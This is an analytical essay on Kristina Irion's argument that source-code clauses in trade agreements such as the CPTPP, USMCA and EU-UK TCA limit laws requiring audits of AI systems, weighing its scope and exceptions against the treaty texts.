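# Kristina Irion on source-code clauses in trade agreements and the regulation of AI

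## Source-code clauses in trade agreements and Irion's work on them

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write to make software, in a programming language that a trained person can read. These instructions are usually converted into machine-readable object code before a computer runs them, and vendors of commercial software often ship only the object code. Someone who has the source code can see how a product works, copy it and look for faults. Companies therefore tend to guard their source code as a trade secret, and regulators sometimes want to read it.

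Over the past decade, a growing number of trade agreements have included a source-code clause, which forbids the signatory governments to demand source code from each other's companies. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, argues that these clauses also cover the algorithms inside AI systems and the technical interfaces through which outsiders test those systems. If she is right, a state that has signed an agreement with such a clause has less room to pass laws requiring independent audits of AI.

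### What the clause forbids and who can enforce it

The CPTPP, the 2018 trade agreement among eleven Pacific-rim countries that the UK has since joined, contains a typical source-code clause. Irion (2021) reproduces this clause, Article 14.17, in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*. The article binds governments, so a private customer can insist on seeing the code before signing a contract without breaching it. It bars demands for "transfer", where the company hands over a copy, or "access", where an inspector reads the code without taking a copy. It protects software owned by a person, including a company, of another party to the agreement. It applies when the government makes disclosure a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The USMCA, the 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has the same limitation. The clauses in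 the EU's agreements with Japan and the UK omit it and forbid the demand outright.

Many trade rules let a government regulate as it likes so long as it treats foreign suppliers no worse than its own. Source-code clauses are stricter because, as Irion (2022) points out in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, they apply even to laws that neither discriminate nor keep anyone out of the market. Suppose a CPTPP country made every seller of off-the-shelf credit-scoring software give its source code to a testing laboratory before launch. The clause would cover a Japanese seller's code, but a domestic seller would have no complaint under the treaty. Unless an exception applied, the legislature would have to exempt foreign firms, rewrite the law or remain in breach.

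The Japanese company could not bring that complaint itself. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* that the owners of source code normally cannot invoke the clause. The company has to persuade its home government to take the case to a dispute panel. The panel cannot strike down a law that breaches the clause, but the losing state must bring the law into compliance or face retaliation, usually the loss of trade benefits. The clause can also have an effect without a dispute, if officials cut back a bill to fit their treaty commitments. Jones and colleagues, relying on a press report, write that the EU did this with its AI Act.

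### Irion's publications and who paid for them

Irion first warned about source-code clauses in *Prospective Policy Study on Artificial Intelligence and EU Trade Policy* (Irion and Williams, 2020), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs commissioned. The study also covered data flows and the position of developing countries, among other topics. Irion and Williams advised that trade law should not set rules for AI before the EU had made its own, and that EU trade policy should not rule out laws requiring AI systems to be transparent and open to audit.

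Irion made the argument most fully in the 2021 study, which the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, commissioned while the EU was promoting a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). She concluded that the clause restricts the EU's right to regulate AI "in several important ways". It would put proposals then under discussion at risk unless they fitted the treaty's general exceptions, the grounds on which a state can justify a breach in the public interest. These included the European Commission's idea that certified centres should test high-risk AI before sale, and a recommendation by Germany's Data Ethics Commission for a live interface through which a regulator could continuously monitor potentially harmful systems. Irion proposed that the European Commission either drop the clause, since copyright and trade-secret law already protect code, or narrow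 it by limiting it to forced technology transfer or exempting measures on algorithmic accountability.

Irion presented the findings to members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). In Stolton's news report *EU Artificial Intelligence regulation at risk in WTO e-commerce deal, study says* (2021), the head of vzbv's Brussels office concluded from the study that trade agreements must not stand in the way of the EU's own policies.

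The 2022 paper was presented at FAccT, a conference attended largely by computer scientists, and makes the same argument there. In her acknowledgements, Irion says that it draws on the vzbv study and discloses a subgrant of 5,000 dollars from the Digital Trade Alliance, managed by the Washington advocacy group Public Citizen. The 2024 brief, addressed to the UK government, lists no funder. It presents the joint view of eight authors, including specialists in trade policy, labour law and intellectual property, so readers cannot attribute a given sentence to Irion. It is also not fully independent support for her, because it cites her 2022 paper on the disputed point about interfaces.

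Both vzbv and Public Citizen favour tighter control of technology companies. In Public Citizen's *U.S. Decision on WTO E-Commerce Talks Today Is a Welcome Step*, the director of its trade campaign applauded the United States for no longer supporting the source-code clause. These positions are a good reason to check Irion's reading against the treaty texts, but a weaker reason to discount her, because she had raised the same concern in work for a foreign ministry a year before the vzbv study.

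### Forced technology transfer

Governments that want the clause justify it as a defence against forced technology transfer, which means making a foreign firm hand over proprietary technology as a condition of market access. Irion quotes a 2019 paper by the OECD researchers Andrea Andrenelli, Julien Gourdon and Evdokia Moïsé, which reports companies' complaints about this. The companies say authorities use registration, certification and approval procedures to ask, formally or informally, for sensitive information that seems unnecessary for the procedure, sometimes including source code.

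A company in that position has little leverage. It loses the market if it refuses, and if it complies, an official holds the code and can pass it to a local competitor. No later judgment can make the code secret again. Trade-secret law offers a remedy only after the leak, often in the courts of the state that made the demand. Even Jones and colleagues, who would prefer to drop the clause, concede that enforcing intellectual property abroad has "well-known problems and pitfalls". A treaty ban applies before the code is handed over, and it gives the company's home government standing to object. Irion herself calls such demands "extortionate", though she adds that technology transfer can also serve legitimate ends, such as the development of poorer countries.

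American business groups treat the ban as a basic trade rule. When Washington withdrew its support in October 2023, CCIA (2023), a trade association of computer and communications companies, counted source-code protection among the "core trade rules". Murphy (2023), of the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that the reversal would quickly hurt American companies and their workers. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Congress had approved the aim of shielding American code from foreign governments, by 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. Those votes were on the USMCA as a whole, so they are weak evidence of what members thought about its source-code article.

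Irion replies that the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States write the clause into agreements with one another, even though nobody accuses them of forcing technology transfers. She explains this as the spread of a template. These governments regard the clause as a "gold standard", and each new agreement that contains it strengthens their position in the next negotiation. The explanation fits the facts, but a supporter of the clause could also accept it, because building a norm among friendly states is an ordinary way to put pressure on others.

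Jones and colleagues go further, saying that the governments that do force transfers have not signed agreements containing the clause. They also find little compelling evidence that the clause gives companies any protection beyond what intellectual property law already offers. They do not name these governments or cite a survey. China, the usual target of the complaint, has kept the clause out of its largest regional agreement and opposed it at the WTO, which supports their claim about who has signed. So the clause has probably done little against forced transfers so far. It is harder to say whether the strategy behind it has failed, because China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021, and membership would normally bind it to Article 14.17.

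### How the clause spread

The CPTPP's source-code clause comes from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States helped to negotiate, signed in 2016 and then abandoned. The clause covers only mass-market software. The USMCA drops that limit and also covers algorithms expressed in the code, and the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement of 2019 largely copies the USMCA. The EU adopted a clause in 2018, in its agreement with Japan and its agreement in principle with Mexico, and put a more elaborate one into the Trade and Cooperation Agreement that has governed its trade with the UK since 2021 (the EU-UK TCA). The UK has since agreed clauses with Australia, Singapore and Ukraine.

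Some agreements from the same years have no source-code clause. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which fifteen Asia-Pacific states including China signed in 2020, has a chapter on electronic commerce but no such clause. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand also left it out of their 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Irion describes as one of the most innovative of its kind. The omission changes little for these three countries, because they all belong to the CPTPP and its source-code clause applies between them anyway.

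New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that the CPTPP's source-code clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in the design and training data of algorithms. Jones and colleagues report that the government then stopped negotiating such clauses, and its agreement with the UK has none. However, its agreement with the EU, which they also cite, does contain one.

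### The talks at the WTO

A clause agreed at the WTO would have covered far more countries than any of these agreements. Early in 2019, seventy-six WTO members announced negotiations on electronic commerce, known as the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI). The EU's proposal that year would have barred members from requiring transfer of, or access to, source code, with some exceptions. Canada's, dated 11 June 2019, repeated the USMCA article almost word for word. Japan and the United States kept their texts confidential, and Irion presumed that the American text resembled Canada's. China's proposal did not mention source code.

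By August 2020 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, had merged the proposals into a single document marking where members agreed and disagreed. A first consolidated draft leaked. In her 2022 paper Irion described source code as still controversial, with Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the United States favouring a ban and China and some developing countries opposing it.

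The United States, the most powerful supporter of source-code clauses, then changed its position. In a statement of 24 October 2023, USTR (2023), the Office of the United States Trade Representative, said that many countries were re-examining their approaches to data and source code. To leave "enough policy space" for those debates, the United States had removed its support for proposals that might hinder them. American officials told the other negotiators in Geneva about the change the next day, according to the legal alert *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023).

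The reversal is often taken as support for Irion's side, and it does offer some, since a government that had promoted the clause now worried about its effect on domestic regulation. But USTR did not adopt her legal claim. It said only that trade rules might prejudice a debate still going on at home, not that the clause forbids audits of AI. The statement also did not affect the clauses the United States had already signed with Mexico, Canada and Japan.

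Negotiators finished the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce without the source-code clause. They published their text in July 2024, according to *Interim Arrangements for the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce Adopted* (2026), a release from METI, Japan's trade ministry. The governments leading the talks attached a factsheet to their joint release, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), which lists subjects from electronic signatures and customs duties to spam and cybersecurity, but not source code. D. Ravi Kanth, a journalist critical of the talks, writes that the Biden administration had the provisions on source code and data flows removed. China's resistance may also have contributed to the removal.

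The agreement is not yet in force, and its legal status is in dispute. Its supporters asked the WTO's General Council to add it to the organisation's rules in February and December 2025, but the Council could not reach consensus either time, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 28 March 2026, a group of 66 members adopted interim arrangements to apply it among themselves once 45 of them have formally accepted it. The United States did not join, which Kanth attributes to disagreements over security exceptions, personal data and procedure. In July, when the group had 67 members, India and Pakistan challenged its use of WTO institutions, and the American delegation said the deal was not a WTO agreement, as reported in Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

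Singapore's ambassador has called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target" for the 45 acceptances, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO: DG accused of legitimising "illegal" JSI E-Commerce Agreement*. Ziegler (2026) notes in *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* that Switzerland's domestic consultation runs until 28 January 2027. Even if the agreement enters into force, it will impose no source-code obligations on its parties, although it allows them to reopen negotiations on subjects they left out. For now, Irion's argument concerns the obligations in the regional and bilateral agreements.

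## What the ban on demanding source code covers

A dispute panel would have to decide what the clause protects before considering any exception. Irion points out that none of the agreements she studied defines "source code of software". The panel would therefore turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret treaties. Under Article 31, a term has its ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, unless the parties intended a special meaning.

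### Algorithms

Irion's reading of the ordinary meaning of source code starts from the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "a program in a source language". The definition does not require the code to be important or secret, so it covers code that draws a menu as well as code that scores loan applicants. It also covers code that a company took over from other developers.

An algorithm is a procedure for solving a problem, and it starts as an idea. Irion draws on the geographer Rob Kitchin, who describes how programmers translate a task into a structured set of rules (pseudo-code) and then translate the pseudo-code into source code. She reads the clause as protecting the algorithm only after the second translation. A government could ask a lender to explain in plain words how it weighs income against debt, but could not ask it to hand over the program that does this.

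In machine learning, a program derives the rule from data, so nobody writes it by hand. Irion argues that machine-generated code and graphical programming languages still count as source code, because they are among the latest developments in programming languages. She cites Wikipedia for this, which is weak support for interpreting a treaty. Her conclusion is reasonable for a script that a machine writes in an ordinary programming language, since the dictionary definition of source code does not depend on who wrote the program. It is less obvious that a trained model counts, because it consists mostly of numbers.

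The USMCA also bans demands for "an algorithm expressed in that source code", words that the EU's agreements lack. Irion infers that the EU's clauses protect algorithms anyway, because the USMCA's phrase presupposes that source code expresses algorithms. However, interpreters usually try to give every phrase in a treaty some effect, and this one might stop a government from demanding the algorithm in another form, such as a flow chart. The UK's agreement with Ukraine rules out that wider protection in a footnote, quoted by Jones and colleagues, which covers algorithms embedded in source code but excludes their expression "in any other form, including in prose". Irion is right about the code itself under either reading, because nobody can hand over source code without the algorithm it expresses.

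### How the prohibitions differ

The prohibitions vary in which software they protect and which demands they forbid, even before any exceptions apply.

| Agreement | Software protected | Names algorithms? | Demands forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Mass-market software, except where used for critical infrastructure | No | Conditions of import, distribution, sale or use |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | All | Yes | Conditions of import, distribution, sale or use |
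| US-Japan, Article 17 | All | Yes | Conditions of import, distribution, sale or use |
| EU-Japan, Article 8.73 | All | No | Any |
| EU-UK TCA, Article 207 | All | No | Any |

The CPTPP leaves regulators the most room because its ban covers only mass-market software. A credit-scoring package sold to hundreds of lenders is mass-market software, but a system that one bank commissions for itself probably is not. The CPTPP article does not define the term, so some cases will be unclear, such as a widely sold model that a supplier has adapted for a single hospital.

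The wording about conditions matters most once a product is on sale. Suppose a consumer agency orders a foreign company to show the code of a product already in the shops, and fines it for refusing. Under the CPTPP or the USMCA, the government could argue that disclosure is not a condition of sale, because the company may keep selling the product. The company would reply that a duty attached to everything it sells amounts to a condition of sale. Under Article 207, the government could not make this argument and would need an exception. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, describes Article 207 as a ban on forcing disclosure "as a condition of market entry". That description matches the usual justification for these clauses, but the article contains no such limit.

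### Audits through an interface

Irion distinguishes two ways of auditing an algorithm. In a white-box audit, the auditor analyses the source code. This takes money, expertise and access to proprietary material, so she recommends it for tracing a known problem. American academics used it to find the section of Volkswagen's code that cheated diesel emissions tests. In a black-box audit, the auditor compares inputs with outputs without reading the code. In one of her hypothetical cases, a household assistant quotes Alice a higher price for a soda maker than it quotes Bob. To find out whether sex explains the difference, a consumer authority would have to compare many such offers.

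An auditor can run some black-box tests on a public website. Larger tests usually need an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send queries to a system and receive its outputs. Companies often treat their APIs as proprietary, so a legislature that wants such tests may have to require companies to give auditors access.

A law requiring white-box audits clearly falls within the prohibition, since the auditor needs access to the code. The EU's negotiators seem to have expected this, because their text states that the treaty's general exceptions apply to certification procedures. That statement would be unnecessary if certification could never breach the clause.

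Irion's most contestable claim is that a law requiring black-box audits through an API also breaches the clause. She reasons that APIs are written in source code and the clause protects all source code, so a government that requires access to an API requires access to something the clause protects.

But using an interface is different from reading its code. An auditor who queries a credit-scoring API sends an applicant's details and gets back a score, while the code stays on the company's server. Irion herself writes that testing through an API "does not require access to an algorithm's source code as such". In the 2021 study she describes a breach as a measure that "effectively divulges software source code", and a query does not do that. Her best reply is that trade tribunals tend to read undefined words such as "access" broadly when a measure restricts trade. But a panel would also have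 to read "source code" as including the behaviour of a running program, and then every customer who used the software would have access to its source code.

Jones and colleagues write, more cautiously, that even a fairly narrow definition of source code "may reasonably include" APIs, because these contain code meant for outsiders. This is true of part of an API, since outside programmers need the names of commands and the format of the data, which a company may supply as lines of code. A law that forced a company to publish such lines for an internal API could therefore breach the clause. A legislature could avoid this by letting the company describe the format in prose or run the auditor's queries itself.

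Companies have a commercial reason to restrict queries. According to *The heart of AI is not the code it is the weights*, a legal commentary in The Leaflet, a rival who observes a model's behaviour through an API can, with enough effort, partly reconstruct the model. But the company does not lose source code this way.

Some laws would go further and prescribe how an interface must work, for example by requiring a standard port for auditors, so the company would have to write or change code. Irion thinks such laws would also breach the EU's clause, as would rules on interoperability and information security. She cites a sentence in the CPTPP that lets governments require "the modification of source code" where software must change to comply with the law. She reasons that this sentence would be unnecessary if the prohibition did not cover such orders.

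This inference is weak, because a company can change its code without showing it to anyone and negotiators often add a sentence for reassurance. It also fits badly with her reading of the USMCA, where she treats extra words as confirming what the clause already meant, not as proof that it would otherwise reach further. In both cases she chooses the reading that makes the prohibition wider. Under the CPTPP itself, the sentence allows regulators to require code changes, provided the law they are enforcing is otherwise consistent with the agreement.

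TACD, a forum of American and European consumer organisations, has raised a similar worry about right-to-repair laws in New York, Minnesota and Colorado. It says these laws do not explicitly require source code but cover keys and utilities "that could be legally construed as such". But a key is not a program, and a repairer can run a utility without seeing its source code. A company could claim in lobbying that the laws require source code, but that argument would probably fail before a panel.

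### Model weights and training data

If the clause mostly doesn't restrict black-box audits, it matters mainly for auditors who need to look inside a system. Jones and colleagues argue that audits become more thorough as access increases. In their usage, white-box access includes access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which measure how small changes would alter the result). An auditor can examine all of these without reading much source code.

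Whether the clause protects them is uncertain. Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code and conclude that the term has no ordinary meaning to rely on. On that view, it might reasonably include training data and datasets as well as algorithms. This is a change from Irion's earlier work, whose argument rests entirely on the ordinary meaning. The lack of a settled definition proves less than Jones and colleagues suggest, because a panel has to interpret the term even if experts disagree about it. Training data is the least plausible item on their list, since a table of past loans, for example, does not instruct a computer to do anything.

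Weights are a closer case because a model cannot run without them, but intellectual property lawyers generally distinguish them from code. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, published by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, explains that copyright protects only the code of a neural network, while protection for the model depends on a mix of rights that may include trade secrets. The Leaflet describes weights as numerical parameters that may not qualify for copyright. Neither source discusses trade agreements, but both are evidence of how lawyers use the words. The footnote in the UK-Ukraine agreement also supports this distinction, since a file of numbers is a form other than source code.

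The best argument that the clause covers weights is its purpose. If negotiators wanted to stop governments from seizing valuable technology, weights are a more obvious thing to protect than code, which The Leaflet calls "often unremarkable" in a modern language model. But a panel may use a treaty's purpose only to interpret its words, not to replace them, so a demand for weights alone probably does not breach the existing clauses. *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (Hsu, 2025) examines how the clauses apply to generative AI, particularly their exceptions, which would matter more if a panel decided that the clauses cover weights.

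So the clause may obstruct AI audits less than Irion's work suggests, and protect AI developers less than its supporters hope. Irion herself notes that developers share most AI algorithms as open-source code, and that training data often matters more than the algorithm. She adds that training turns this shared material into something proprietary. The clause still covers hand-written scoring rules and the ordinary software around a model, such as code that prepares its inputs or filters its answers.

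### Overlap with copyright and trade-secret law

Irion also argues that the clause is unnecessary. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect trade secrets and to protect computer programs by copyright, in source or object code. She writes that owners can already invoke both rights against a government's disclosure requirements, so the clause adds a third layer of protection that nobody has properly justified.

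The three layers do different things, however. Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote the code. As *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains, it can stop blatant copying but not a competitor who implements the same algorithm independently. Trade-secret law fills some of that gap. But Irion quotes Sanya Reid Smith, of the advocacy group Third World Network, as saying that TRIPS only requires countries to let owners sue people who obtain or use a secret dishonestly. By contrast, a government breaches the source-code clause just by demanding the code, even if the official who reads it is honest and nobody copies it.

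The clause also protects code that is not a trade secret, so a company relying on it does not have to show that its code qualifies as one. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article from about 2019, describes the paradox that nobody can tell whether code is a trade secret without examining it, so companies just assert that it is. In one American case, supposedly proprietary breathalyser software turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably were not trade secrets.

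These differences weaken Irion's claim that the clause is redundant, because supporters want a ban on the demand itself, which TRIPS leaves out. But they strengthen her complaint that the clause goes too far. Jones and colleagues add that the clause is inconsistent with the right to reverse-engineer software, which UK and EU copyright law recognise. That worry seems overstated, since a law that lets a competitor reverse-engineer a program does not require its owner to hand anything over.

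### Proposals to drop or narrow the clause

Irion wanted the European Commission to drop the clause at least until it had clarified the clause's effect on EU digital policy, but the Commission has kept it in its bilateral agreements. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, still lists bans on demanding source code in the EU's new digital trade agreements among the barriers to software oversight.

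Irion also drafted two narrower versions of the ban. Under option 2a, governments could not demand source code "with the purpose of re/using it in a dishonest commercial manner". This would allow all honest audits, including white-box ones, but it would make the clause hard to enforce. A government that wanted the code for a local company would not admit it, so the complaining state would have to prove the motive, perhaps before anyone had misused the code. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned of this danger in a 2020 submission that Irion quotes, saying governments could use "algorithmic transparency" as an excuse. Option 2b avoids the need to prove motive by keeping the prohibition and exempting audits, with safeguards against leaks.

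Jones and colleagues would replace the source-code clause by extending the trade-secrets article that many agreements already contain. The extended article would cover accessing, disclosing or using source code in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". A panel could then judge what a government did with the code rather than what it intended.

If the UK keeps the clause, they want it to define source code narrowly and state that APIs are out of scope. This is the easiest change for software companies to accept, since querying an API reveals no code, but it would not help a regulator who needs to read the code. If new agreements exclude APIs, a company could also argue that older agreements without those words must cover them, just as Irion reasons from the CPTPP's sentence on modification. Negotiators could reduce that risk by presenting the exclusion as a clarification. Parties to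 agreements already in force could adopt a joint interpretation, which a panel would have to take into account under the Vienna Convention.

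## Exceptions written into the clauses and Irion's verdict on them

A demand for source code does not breach the treaty if it fits one of the exceptions written into the clause itself. Irion calls these exceptions the "first line of defense". The second is the treaty's general exceptions, which set stricter conditions, so a government would much rather rely on the first. Whether it can do so depends on who wants the code, for what purpose and at what stage.

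### Who may demand code, and when

The table covers four agreements and the clause that the EU proposed at the WTO in 2019, which is not in the final WTO text. It lists only demands by public authorities and omits code that a company supplies under a contract.

| Text | Who may demand code | For what purpose | Before a suspected breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Any authority, including courts | Patent applications, granted patents and patent disputes | Yes, but only for patents |
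| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Regulators and courts | A specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Disputed |
| EU-Japan, Article 8.73 | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities | Remedying a violation of competition law | No |
| | Courts, tribunals and administrative authorities | Protecting and enforcing intellectual property | Not stated |
| EU-UK TCA, Article 207 | Courts and tribunals | Any, on the likeliest reading | Not stated |
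| | Competition authorities | Preventing or remedying distortions of competition | Yes |
| | Regulators | Protecting the safety of users online | Not stated |
| | Any authority | Protecting and enforcing intellectual property | Not stated |
| EU's 2019 WTO proposal | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities | Remedying a violation of competition law | No |
| | Any authority | Protecting and enforcing intellectual property | Not stated |

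The CPTPP's exceptions give regulators the least access to source code. Irion describes access for courts and competition authorities as a recurring exception, but the CPTPP's only exception for access concerns patents. Its sentence about modifying code does not let anyone read the code. Even without an exception, the ban may not apply when a court orders a company to produce code as evidence, because the court is arguably not making disclosure a condition of sale or use.

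The European texts differ in small but important ways. In the agreement with Japan, the words "to remedy a violation of competition law" apply to courts and tribunals as well as to competition authorities. Article 207 repeats the words "a requirement" before it mentions competition authorities, which suggests that the competition purpose limits only them. A court hearing a discrimination claim could therefore order disclosure under the UK agreement, but would probably need a general exception under the Japanese one. (The appendix to Irion's 2022 paper prints Article 207's exceptions beside the Japanese agreement by mistake, which makes that agreement look more generous than it is.)

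### Individual cases and general laws

Irion concludes that the built-in exceptions serve authorities that investigate one case at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. They do not cover a general law that requires every company in a sector to undergo an independent audit, obtain a certificate or build a standard interface for auditors. They also do not cover a law that opens systems to academics, journalists or consumer groups, because the exceptions let only public bodies demand access.

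Her main example in the 2021 study is an American company's household voice assistant, which about 17 million EU households use. Alice, a German consumer, asks it for the price of a soda maker. Without telling her, it passes her profile to a pricing algorithm on an affiliated marketplace. The algorithm sets a price using her sex, address, socio-economic status and record of returning goods. When she hesitates, the assistant offers her a discount, also personalised. Another consumer, Bob, could buy the same machine for less, but Alice has no way of knowing what other users pay. EU law lets companies charge customers different prices, but not because of their sex.

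According to Irion, an authority could demand the code while investigating this one company, but only once somebody suspects discrimination. A court can order disclosure only after someone has sued, and Alice would need some initial evidence, which the company holds. The authorities could investigate the whole sector, but not permanently. Irion therefore prefers constant monitoring of personalised prices through standard interfaces. A law requiring this would apply to companies that nobody suspects, so she thinks the exceptions would not cover it.

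If, as argued above, querying an interface gives no access to source code, the monitoring law does not need an exception. The limit would apply to a law that required, for example, a yearly inspection of the code behind every pricing algorithm.

For a single investigation, the exceptions are also narrower than Irion says. She was writing about the EU's 2019 proposal, which mentions courts, tribunals and competition authorities but not consumer regulators, and competition law does not normally cover sex discrimination. Article 207 lets regulators demand code only to protect "public safety with regard to users online", which is unlikely to cover the price of a soda maker. The USMCA would allow a demand in this case, because any regulator may require code for a specific investigation.

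In another of Irion's examples, a booking platform scores its users' personalities from their social-media posts. It rates Bob, who works for a wine retailer and posts about Greek mythology, as a risk for psychopathy and substance abuse. A Dutch digital rights group and 70 volunteers compare the results of identical requests and find the algorithm biased. If a law gave outside groups like this one the right to read the scoring code, none of the exceptions written into the clauses would cover that access, even if the group had good reasons for it.

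In *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, agrees with much of Irion's paper but calls her verdict on conformity assessments "debatable". He thinks the exceptions for regulatory examination can be read less restrictively, depending on what counts as a regulatory body and how a country organises checks before sale. He later co-wrote the 2024 brief.

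The USMCA's source-code article covers "inspection" and "examination", and nothing in it suggests that either requires a suspected offence. Health inspectors, for example, visit restaurant kitchens without suspecting one. A regulator could therefore call in the code of a particular product before its launch. A law that sent every product's code to a testing laboratory would be harder to defend, because the article's word "specific" would exclude almost nothing if it covered routine screening. The article also has the company make its code available "to the regulatory body", which seems to leave out a private laboratory. Irion is therefore probably right about blanket audits under the USMCA, but a regulator need not always wait for harm. Her verdict fits the Japanese agreement and the 2019 proposal better, since an authority cannot remedy a violation that has not happened.

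### Certification under Article 207

Under Article 207's paragraph on certification, the general exceptions, the security exceptions and the prudential carve-out (which protects financial regulation) apply to measures "in the context of a certification procedure". The paragraph adds no separate exception for checks before sale, so a law that requires a testing laboratory to read the code still breaches the clause unless the government can meet the conditions of one of these exceptions.

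The next paragraph of the article, by contrast, begins "Nothing in this Article shall affect" and then lists the demands by courts, competition authorities and regulators shown in the table. The government does not have to justify a listed demand any further, but the list does not include certification.

The certification paragraph also opens with "For greater certainty", a phrase treaty drafters use for clarifications. Governments could have relied on the general exceptions for certification anyway, and the paragraph only rules out the argument that those exceptions can never justify reading code in a certification scheme. The EU's 2018 agreement in principle with Mexico says the clause shall not prevent measures that pursue a legitimate public policy objective, such as certification, provided they are "in accordance with" the same exceptions. A government must therefore make the same case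 under the Mexico text, although its wording sounds more generous.

### How later agreements widened the exceptions

Negotiators have since rewritten the exceptions in ways that meet much of Irion's criticism. Under the UK's digital trade agreement with Ukraine, a regulator, a judicial authority or a "designated conformity assessment body" may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for an investigation, inspection or examination. The agreement omits the word "specific", which the USMCA uses. It also protects remedies that a regulator or court later imposes, and requires each government to prevent leaks. Jones and colleagues, including Irion, call this "significant progress" because it allows checks before sale as well as enforcement after harm. They note that the UK's agreement with Singapore also exempts measures for monitoring compliance with codes of conduct and standards.

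They still find gaps in the Ukrainian text. It does not define a designated conformity assessment body, so it is unclear whether the term covers the private auditing firms the UK hopes to rely on. Because the term includes the word "designated", the UK government might partly solve this by formally appointing the firms it wants to use. Ukraine might still object that a commercial auditor is not the kind of body the parties had in mind.

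The exception also leaves out people with good reasons to examine a system before anyone uses it, such as workers' representatives, consumer organisations and local authorities that are not regulators. It does not cover disputes that people settle through arbitration, mediation or a platform's own complaints process. Jones and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know why a platform's AI removed a post.

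These gaps matter only where a law would entitle someone to the code itself. The user whose post was deleted needs an explanation, and so, usually, does a trade union worried about scheduling software. The agreement's footnote excludes prose explanations from the ban, so the UK could require companies to explain their systems to users and unions without an exception. The exception would matter if a union's own expert wanted to check the explanation against the code.

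The EU's agreement with Singapore goes further. It entered into force on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) follows the American approach by limiting the ban to demands for code made as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use. It also preserves the right of regulators, law enforcement, judicial bodies and conformity assessment bodies to demand code "either prior to or following" any of these steps. They may do so to secure compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives, with safeguards against leaks.

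This wording largely answers the complaint that authorities must wait for a breach. It probably covers general laws too, because a conformity assessment body usually has work only when a law requires a whole class of products to pass an assessment. A company could reply that this exception protects the rights of certain bodies, whereas the next one, on competition, expressly mentions requirements under "laws or regulations". The competition exception allows "proportionate and targeted" access to code where necessary to remove barriers to entry in digital markets. The difference in wording is a fair point, but a panel that accepted the company's argument would leave conformity assessment bodies with very little to do.

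Under this agreement, a consumer authority investigating Alice's soda maker could demand the pricing code, and a law could require that the code be assessed before the assistant went on sale. The agreement would still not protect any right of the Dutch digital rights group to see the code.

The EU presents its newer agreements as leaving enough room to regulate. EUbusiness reports that the Commission ensured "the preservation of regulatory space" for legitimate public policy objectives in the Singapore deal. The EU signed a digital trade agreement with South Korea on 10 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU and South Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement*). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says in *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement* that the agreement bans mandatory transfer of source code and that both sides keep their regulatory space. The European Parliament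 must consent before the EU can conclude the agreement. Before the signing, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2025) had raised access to the source code of AI systems as an issue in the agreement.

In the Singapore agreement, the exceptions support the Commission's assurance with respect to public authorities. The article in which both sides "reaffirm their right to regulate" adds little, because it states a principle without exempting anything. Jones and colleagues want the UK to use a stronger version, in which the parties "shall uphold and respect" that right and name the risks of AI as a reason for regulating.

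Defenders can also argue for keeping researchers and consumer groups off the list, since each additional reader makes a leak more likely and outsiders can learn a lot from a system's outputs. Irion answers that regulators cannot do all the work. She quotes researchers who describe regulators as short of capacity and expertise, and points out that journalists, academics and campaigners have uncovered many of the known cases of biased AI. This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to interfaces but a weaker one for giving them code, since groups like the one in her booking example can find bias without it.

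### Public procurement

A government can ask for source code when it buys software. The CPTPP and the UK's agreement with Australia exclude government procurement from their digital trade chapters, so the source-code clause does not apply to it. The EU's agreements exempt code that a company hands over voluntarily, and mention public procurement as an example. Handing over code under a tender is voluntary in the sense that a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline to bid.

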